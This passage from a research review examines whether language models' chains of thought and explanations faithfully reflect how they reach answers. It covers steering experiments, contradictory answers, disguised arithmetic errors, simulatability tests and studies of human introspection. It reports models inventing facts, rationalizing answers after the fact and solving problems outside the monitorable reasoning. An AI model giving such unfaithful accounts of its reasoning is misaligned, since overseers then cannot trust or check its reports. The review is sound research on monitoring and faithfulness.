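A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large change might damage a model's reasoning and leave it guessing, which would flip about half the answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore also pushed the models equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. Pushing along $w$ flipped more answers than pushing in random directions for every model and question type, and the difference was largest for the two biggest models.

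Some models invented facts to support the new answer. One model answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly, but after steering it wrote that Messi was a basketball player. In another case, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

A language model classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. It found 47 cases in which a false premise supported the answer and 40 in which the premises were true but the answer didn't follow. In another 108, a premise was false and the answer didn't follow, which suggests that steering often damaged the models' reasoning in general.

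If steering makes a model write a false statement, such as that Messi plays basketball, the answer may change because of that statement, so the reasoning could still be part of the cause. The lime example is better evidence that the answer can change without the reasoning. But Cox and colleagues kept steering while the models wrote their final answers, so they may have changed some answers at the last moment instead of altering an early decision. They acknowledge this and suggest that future experiments stop steering before the final answer.

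They also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Probes did considerably worse on this model, except on anachronisms, where AUC was again above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes, even on anachronisms. For this model, an answer could be easy to predict early without depending much on the direction that predicted it.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports similar results for models from three families answering multiple-choice questions. As these models read each option, they record near its end how likely it is to be correct. Steering this record made them invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers chose. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

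### When the decision forms later

In one experiment, the decision appeared only near the end of the reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 possible from the conversation text alone. The decision remained barely readable through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, but the probe's AUC rose to 0.976 at the end.

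When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide immediately, without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. This makes it more likely that the reasoning model's early score was low because the model hadn't decided yet, not because the probe was too weak to find a decision.

The high score at the end is harder to interpret. By then, the model may have written something like "the group has the wrong deadline, so I should correct it", and a probe could just be detecting that stated conclusion in the activations.

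Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a related problem with probing a model in the middle of its reasoning. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe trained to identify the next candidate the model would mention was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Probes identified the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in the conclusion, but 85.7% of the time one token before. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting only the word the model is about to write.

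Han and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B, which reasoned at length about general-knowledge questions. A probe could read the model's final answer much more easily than the next candidate it would mention. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Their warning applies less to the probes Cox and colleagues used at the colon, since the next word would normally begin the reasoning rather than state the answer.

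Mendi and Bent also found a problem with tests that cut the reasoning short. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed many of the model's decisions, but some of these changes came from disrupting how it usually works, since without real reasoning it tended to speak at almost every opportunity. Neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so the content of the reasoning had a modest effect.

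### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Models can also justify an answer they have already settled on when nobody has planted a hint or changed their activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things, then asked again in a separate conversation with the order swapped.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

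Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the worse result fitted a general tendency to say yes, or no, to questions of that type. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
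| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. More thinking didn't always help. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose slightly when its thinking limit was raised from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It had declined to answer some questions for lack of information under the lower limit, but sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no under the higher one.

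The models may not have decided before they reasoned. Swapping the order of a question could lead a model to recall different facts, and its answer might then follow from those facts. This explanation remains possible for about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, where the facts changed but the form of the argument didn't. Arcuschin and colleagues think it less likely because the models tended to get a fact right for one question and wrong for the other, in a way that supported the same answer. Different recall also can't explain the about 18% of pairs where the model used the same facts but changed its argument, as Gemini did with the river.

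The test finds only cases in which a model defends contradictory answers, so these rates don't measure how common post-hoc reasoning is. If a model settles on the right answer to both questions before reasoning and then writes a justification, its answers are consistent and the test counts it as faithful. Better models may also contradict themselves less often, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the rates, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and its rate was only 0.45%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

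The researchers also found models reaching correct answers to competition mathematics problems through steps they hadn't justified. One problem asked for which values of $n$ an equation has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for $n = 1$, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger value. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid. In each of three pairs of models from the same developer, the model trained to reason at length took fewer of these shortcuts.

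### Knowing the answer and still working it out

A student who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 can still show how to get there by counting. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to distinguish causing an answer from justifying it. The counting justifies 11 but didn't produce it. A student might also have a strong hunch about a harder sum, but work through it and be ready to change the answer if the working gives a different one. Someone who could read the student's mind beforehand would find an answer already there in both cases.

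A model's reasoning can improve its answers even when the final answer is usually predictable before the reasoning starts. Suppose the model's initial guess is right on 90 of 100 problems, and its reasoning corrects eight of the ten mistakes and changes no other answers. A probe that reads the initial guess would predict the final answer on 92 problems, which could suggest that the answer is nearly always fixed in advance, but the reasoning raises accuracy from 90% to 98%.

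Cox and colleagues found direct evidence that early answers can change. On the anachronism questions, replacing a model's reasoning with "..." changed only 2% to 14% of its answers, so the models rarely needed the reasoning. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78%. The answers therefore weren't fixed in the stronger sense, even though probes could predict them almost perfectly. This shows that reasoning could override the original answers, but it doesn't show that the models' own reasoning had produced them.

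Post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning can also occur on different questions. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), reasoning mostly left the answer unchanged when the model already strongly favored one option, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model favored no option strongly. How often reasoning changes the answer is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness.

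Kang and colleagues altered numbers in individual steps as GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers in stages, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model using the written number should get 641. On average, GPT-OSS-20B followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total from the previous sentence, it gave the original total about half the time.

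They then let the model continue freely after a change and read 60 of the results. In 44, it pointed out the mistake and corrected it, and in two it carried the mistake through to the answer. In eight, it reasoned with the mistake but gave the right answer. In the other six, it disguised the mistake as part of a longer route. For 252 + 175, for example, it wrote "252 + 500 − 325", which gives the right total of 427. The problem gives no reason to subtract 325 other than to make the total come out right.

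Changing a written step may also change how the model reaches its answer. A model uses attention to weight earlier tokens, and it can give less weight to a number that looks wrong. For one of the addition steps, Kang and colleagues made the model keep the attention pattern it used for unaltered sums. It then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. With attention patterns from other altered sums, it did so 14.7% of the time. The model may therefore normally rely on the written number and use another route only when that number has been altered. If so, corrupting the reasoning makes it look less important than it normally is.

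Forcing a model to answer first avoids some of these complications but changes the question. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, made models give an answer and then explain it. Their method, MATCHA, inserts stray tokens into the question to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how much the reasoning changes, $\mathcal{L}_a$ how much the answer changes, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The aim is to spoil the reasoning while keeping the answer correct. In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After the question had acquired some meaningless fragments, DeepSeek-R1-7B still gave the correct answer of 16, but then counted two more balloons for someone called "Amps-bal" and got 18.

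Jiang and colleagues take such cases as evidence that answers and reasoning are only loosely connected. But in MATCHA the answer came first, so the reasoning couldn't have produced it, and the results provide little evidence about models that reason first. The balloon example also isn't a typical rationalization, because the model wrote that its sum of 18 didn't match the answer it had been given, rather than adjusting the sum to reach 16.

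### Training on correct answers

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding only correct final answers. Cox and colleagues speculate that this kind of training makes a model's answers depend more on what it writes, which would explain why steering hardly affected GPT-OSS 20B. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that the training doesn't reliably have this effect.

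They measured this dependence by cutting the reasoning off after each token. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens. The score is the average difference between this probability and the one after all the reasoning:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical. The score is therefore 0 if the answer is 90% likely throughout, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

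Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. The score fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little after training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Rewarding correct answers does not train a model to rely on reasoning it doesn't need.

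Training the model on a small number of good worked solutions before using rewards helped, as did adding rewards for reasoning that affected the answer and let another model work it out. Mendi and Bent had less success rewarding their model for changing its decision when they cut its reasoning short. They suspect that such a reward can teach a model to depend on having some reasoning there, whatever it contains. The same could happen with CIR, which does not compare the reasoning with filler, although requiring that another model can recover the answer gives some protection.

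### Does a chain of thought explain the answer?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that when a model writes plausible steps before its answer, this doesn't mean the steps explain the answer. The experiments with biased prompts, contradictory answers and altered sums support this view, because in each one a reader who trusted the text would sometimes be misled.

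Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argues that alternatives to chains of thought for explaining models also have trouble with faithfulness, and that their explanations are less expressive. This is a good reason to keep reading chains of thought, but it isn't a reason to believe any particular one.

A stronger reply is that a chain of thought is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Kang and colleagues cite Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) for evidence that reasoning influences the answer more in harder tasks. If a model has to write down intermediate results to solve a problem, it can't have had the answer from the start. The results on logical deduction and step-by-step mathematics also support this. But even a hard problem consists of easier steps, and Kang and colleagues suspect that a model may still justify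 some of those after the fact. Writing may also help partly because each extra token allows more computation, regardless of the token's content.

This reply applies to fewer and fewer tasks, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from 6-minute problems for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text before any further training, which developers are always trying to improve. A problem's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needed its written reasoning, and researchers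 have to check what each new model can do without it.

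## Do explanations given afterwards predict what a model will do?

An explanation might be useful even if it played no part in the decision. Suppose a bank's program rejects an application and then writes a letter giving low income as the reason. The applicant will expect a pay rise to help and a new address to make no difference. If the bank's later decisions fit those expectations, the letter was useful. This predictive value is the main practical defence of explanations written afterwards. Researchers test it by measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer given an explanation can predict what the model will do. The observer, or simulator, can be a person, but researchers often use another language model because studies with people are slow and expensive.

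### When the explanation gives the answer away

In the simplest test, the simulator reads a question and the model's explanation, then guesses the model's answer. Answer-conditioned explanations can do very well on this test just by stating the answer. The simulator can predict a loan refusal as easily from "We refused your loan because it rained on Tuesday" as from "We refused your loan because your income is low".

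Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They measure how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy over seeing the question alone. They also show the simulator the explanation without the question, and if it can still name the model's answer, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

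$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

These invented counts show how it works for 100 of the bank's letters:

| Letters | Number | Right from the application alone | Right with the letter too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 90 | 18 points |

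Before the adjustment, the letters seem to add 18 points. The adjusted score is only 7.5 because it gives the 20 letters that don't leak the decision as much weight as the 80 that do, and those 20 make the simulator slightly worse. But the adjustment doesn't remove the advantage of leaking, since the 80 leaking letters would add the same 25 points if each contained only the word "refused". If all 100 letters leaked, there would be no non-leaking group and so no adjusted score, as Jiang and colleagues found in *RORA*.

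Hase and colleagues used the measure to compare explanations written with and without access to the answer. They tested two designs on the sentence pairs of Camburu and colleagues and the everyday questions of Rajani and colleagues. In the first design, a single network learned both to answer and to explain. In the second, a separate network read the explanations before choosing an answer. The answer-conditioned version of this second design wrote an explanation supporting each candidate answer, as NILE does.

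| Design and task | Written without the answer | Written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One network, sentence pairs | −15.8 | 4.3 |
| One network, everyday questions | −7.1 | −1.3 |
| Separate networks, sentence pairs | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Separate networks, everyday questions | 3.8 | 10.3 |

The answer-conditioned explanations scored higher in all four comparisons, although most of these scores are uncertain by several points. They may not have been better accounts of the decision, however. A network that writes its explanation without the answer may argue for one option and then choose another, which misleads the simulator. A network that already has the answer can avoid this mismatch without any information about what led to the answer.

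People also seem to like explanations that reveal the answer. When crowdworkers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could identify the answer from the explanation alone.

### Predicting answers to other questions

A stricter test is to ask the simulator about a different question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, for religious reasons. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered no.

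Chen and colleagues call this kind of test counterfactual simulatability. Language models wrote six or ten related questions for each explanation. Annotators judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, using common sense to fill gaps, and the researchers dropped questions with no implied answer. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's real answer matched the implied one. The researchers also measured generality, or how varied those questions were, because an explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question isn't very informative.

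Average precision was 79.8% on yes-or-no questions that required several facts, and 89.0% on a task of choosing the better of two replies to a post, where GPT-4 replaced the annotators. Random guessing would get about 50% on either task. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well the annotators could predict the answers without the explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

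Precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility (0.012), while the correlation between different people's plausibility ratings was 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations any better at predicting its behaviour.

The test did detect one kind of false explanation. Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the other answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, because the model had to make claims that it would otherwise contradict. The test therefore gives useful evidence against explanations of answers that a model would never have given, but it is much less useful for telling apart two explanations of an answer the model gave, if both fit its other answers.

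### Gains on newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most were real or realistic records, such as descriptions of two patients that differed in at most two details, and the rest were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. A simulator received both cases and the model's answer to the first, then predicted the model's answer to the second, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. Because the simulator always had the first answer, an explanation couldn't improve the predictions just by revealing it.

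Explanations improved the average accuracy of five simulators for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, about 36% of the possible 28.8-point improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

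The two strongest simulators gained only about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Without an explanation, all five often predicted that the model's answer would change when it didn't, and the explanations reduced this error. This may be because an explanation shows which details matter, or because any sensible argument for the first answer makes a simulator more likely to predict that answer again. Explanations from other models produced most of the same gain.

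Results also varied widely between tasks. Explanations closed 42.8% of the gap on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions considerably worse. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In an income task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of an explanation, then gave a different answer when those details changed.

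A language model acting as the simulator may also ignore the explanations and solve the task itself, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Their simulators had to predict the output of small classifiers, such as one that infers people's professions from short biographies. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, without having seen any of its predictions or explanations. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions very little.

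To prevent this, researchers can replace names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". But Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation then just linked "Class_0" with "surgeon". That explanation revealed what the label meant but nothing about how the classifier worked, so leakage can be a problem even when the simulator predicts new cases.

These results are a reason to be cautious about high scores, but they don't undermine the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, since their simulators could also solve the task without an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, descriptions of a model's activations produced by three tools. They searched for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to see what would change it. Another language model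 tried to predict the effects of these edits from the original conversation, and the descriptions didn't improve its predictions. They usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never presented one as the cause of the other.

### Before or after the answer

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between how well reasoning written before an answer and a justification written afterwards predict a model's behaviour. They had expected the reasoning to predict it better, as we might if the reasoning helps to produce the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the same comparison for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, using two language models as judges. The table shows precision for Chen and colleagues and, for Hong and Roth, the gain in accuracy from reading the explanation.

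| Test | Explanation before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-3.5, factual questions | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-4, factual questions | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-3.5, choosing replies | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-4, choosing replies | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Hong and Roth: weaker judge | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
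| Hong and Roth: stronger judge | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

These are older models, but a related comparison on the Qwen 3 models supports the same conclusion. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations the models gave users predicted their behaviour better than their chains of thought did. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, so the simulators may have had trouble finding the important parts.

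The scores may be similar because much of the reasoning written before the answer was also post-hoc, or because both kinds of explanation draw on the same general beliefs. If GPT-4 associates Morocco with a lack of pork, it can write this before or after it answers the question about the sandwich, and a reader will make the same predictions either way. In that case, the test measures whether GPT-4 holds the belief and applies it consistently, but not whether the belief produced the answer. Similar scores therefore don't show that explanations written afterwards are as faithful as reasoning written first.

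Explanations also made people much more confident without making them much more accurate. When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers in Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language-model judges had much larger gains, but they could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often.

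### Mentioning the word that mattered

Researchers can also change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that researchers usually don't know how a model reached its answer. But if changing the input changes the answer, they know that the change mattered. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a model's input. If the answer changed and the new explanation mentioned none of the inserted words, they judged the explanation unfaithful.

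A model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, therefore also count how often explanations mention inserted words that made no difference. Their score is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose that researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and that 10 of them change the answer:

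| Explanations | Mentions of the 10 words that mattered | Mentions of the 90 that didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 9 | 0.27 |
| Long | 8 | 45 | 0.18 |
| Whole input repeated | 10 | 90 | None |

On the original test, the long explanations score twice as high as the short ones, and repeating the input gets a perfect score. But a word's appearance in a long explanation is weaker evidence that the word mattered, because the long explanations also mention half of the irrelevant words.

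Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Within each model family, larger models tended to mention more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that didn't. They also compared models trained to follow instructions with models that only imitated human explanations from a few examples. Differences between these two groups were often due to length, since longer explanations mentioned more of the important words but also more of the unimportant ones.

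Imitating people worked surprisingly well, given that the people who wrote those explanations had no information about the models. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people and capable models may find the same words important. If there is one natural way to solve a problem, a plausible explanation will often name what the model used, even if the model is only writing what a person would write. The test is therefore least informative when the obvious explanation is true, and researchers would learn more from problems that a model could solve in several plausible ways.

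The test can also give the wrong result when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a bank's program refuses anyone who has a low income or three missed payments. Adding three missed payments to a low-income applicant's file won't change the refusal, so the test counts a letter that mentions them as a false alarm, even if the program relied on both facts.

### A habit or this decision?

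All these tests run the model again on a different input, so good predictions are evidence of what the model tends to do. An explanation can be right about that tendency and still be wrong about a particular decision.

In the earlier bank example, the program refused 740 of 1,000 applications, 540 because of income and 200 because of the postcode. Suppose every refusal letter blames income, and the income route would approve any of these applicants if their income doubled. If the bank reruns the refused applications with double the income, the program will again choose a route at random for each one. It will approve everyone on the income route and half of those on the postcode route, or 80% overall. A reader who trusted the letters and predicted approval would be right that often, even though the letters gave the wrong reason for 27% of the original refusals.

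Suppose one letter correctly attributes the refusal to the postcode. Its reader would expect a higher income to make no difference, and would be wrong 80% of the time. A false explanation of this refusal would therefore score higher on the test than a true one, because it better predicts the bank's next decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a similar objection to judging faithfulness from single runs, since a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen between two crashes "arbitrarily". To check this, Mayne and colleagues would have had to ask the question many times and see whether the choice varied, but their test collected only one answer per question. But randomness explains only part of what the models' explanations missed. A simulator that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to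 every question would have closed 78% of the gap, compared with 36% for one that read its explanations.

A habit can also have exceptions that aren't random. In another dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle may describe many of its choices, but it applied equally to both versions. Unless the choice varies by chance, something else must have influenced at least one of them.

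To support a claim about one decision, researchers have to change the suspected cause in that same case and run both versions many times. Karvonen and colleagues did this for a mistake by Gemma 3 27B, which misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but the first wasn't the maximum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b". If those rates are accurate, at least 25 of the 26 mistakes wouldn't have happened with neutral names, so someone who blames the names for any one of them is very likely to be right.

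Effects are often weaker than this. If the new names had only reduced the mistakes from 26 to 13, at least half of the original mistakes would have depended on the names, but the experiment couldn't show which ones. An explanation that blamed the names every time would be right about the model's general tendency but could be wrong about up to half of the mistakes. To identify which mistakes depended on the names, researchers would need evidence from the runs themselves, such as the model's activations.

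## Does a model know more about its decision than an outsider does?

A model that explains its own answer may have evidence of how it reached that answer, because its activations from the decision are still available while it writes. To find out whether the model uses them, researchers can give an outsider the same question and answer and ask why the model answered as it did. If the outsider is right as often as the model, the model's explanations are no better than an informed guess.

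In the bank example, an outsider who knows how often the program uses each route and always blames income will correctly explain 73% of the refusals. If the program explained its own refusals with 90% accuracy, that would be evidence that it had information about individual runs, but 73% accuracy would not. To make this comparison, researchers need cases where they already know the cause (the ground truth) and an outsider who knows as much as possible about everything except the run.

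### People and their observers

The test comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their decisions by judging what would plausibly cause them, as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they decided. In one study, 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

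In another study, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it without the pairs.

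Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that adds a comparison with outsiders, which both earlier studies lack. Women read a long application for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and then reported how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the application guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

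| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is not evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

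Each of these correlations covers only five details, and the experiment measured only average effects. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others like her less, its average effect could be zero even if every reader reported her reaction correctly. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. A study described on the website Edge is less open to this objection. Women recorded their moods and possible influences on them, such as the day of the week, every day for two months. Their later opinions about what had influenced their moods didn't match their records, and strangers' guesses were just as accurate.

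People did much better in a recent set of experiments. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average participant's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money by working out the weights, were less accurate than the participants.

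The difference may be partly due to better methods. Earlier studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. Their results are good evidence that people know something about their priorities that isn't obvious from their choices. But the participants reported on a pattern across 100 choices, and someone may know that they care most about size without knowing why they picked one particular flat.

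### Defending a choice that nobody made

Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants saw photographs of two faces and pointed to the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants pointed out the swap in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing the face in the photograph, which couldn't have been why they chose it because they had rejected it.

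Detection rates vary widely between experiments. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad faces. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes to ratings they had given.

Grassi and colleagues also suspected that people often notice a swap but don't mention it, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or feel awkward about contradicting the experimenter. They tested 64 people on a computer, swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps even when participants said nothing, and many participants could later identify swaps they hadn't reported. These later reports make it likely that many participants consciously noticed swaps,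 although wider pupils alone don't prove this and some comparisons involved as few as 11 people.

If so, choice blindness is weaker evidence that people don't know what they chose. Their explanations are still risky to rely on, because some participants apparently knew they hadn't chosen the picture in front of them and still gave reasons for choosing it.

### A common origin

An explanation can report on a decision only if something involved in the decision also influenced the explanation. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) looked for such a connection in T5, an early language model that they trained to give an answer and then an explanation. They added random noise to the numbers that represented the question inside the model. If the answers and explanations had failed at different levels of noise, they would probably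 have come from largely separate processes.

One question was about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. With moderate noise (variance 15), the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. At a variance of 20, it could no longer give that answer or a sensible explanation. Across all questions, accuracy also fell most between these two levels, and the explanations at 20 were the least useful to another model trying to find the right answer.

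Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this kind of association as necessary for a faithful explanation, but not sufficient. The noise damages the question, which the model needs both to answer and to explain, so the two can fail at the same point even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model chose its answer. The model also writes its answer first. Once the noise has turned the answer into nonsense, an explanation based only on the question and answer will probably be nonsense too. An outsider given the noisy question and the model's answer to it might therefore pass this test.

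In a second test, the words that most influenced T5's answers also tended to influence its explanations. This ties the explanations more closely to the answers, but an outsider who found the same words important would show the same pattern. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accuracy alone often can't establish introspection, and proposes looking for computation inside the model that contributes to both the decision and the report. But making a decision and explaining it both require understanding the question, so researchers would have to distinguish that shared computation from the computation that determined the answer.

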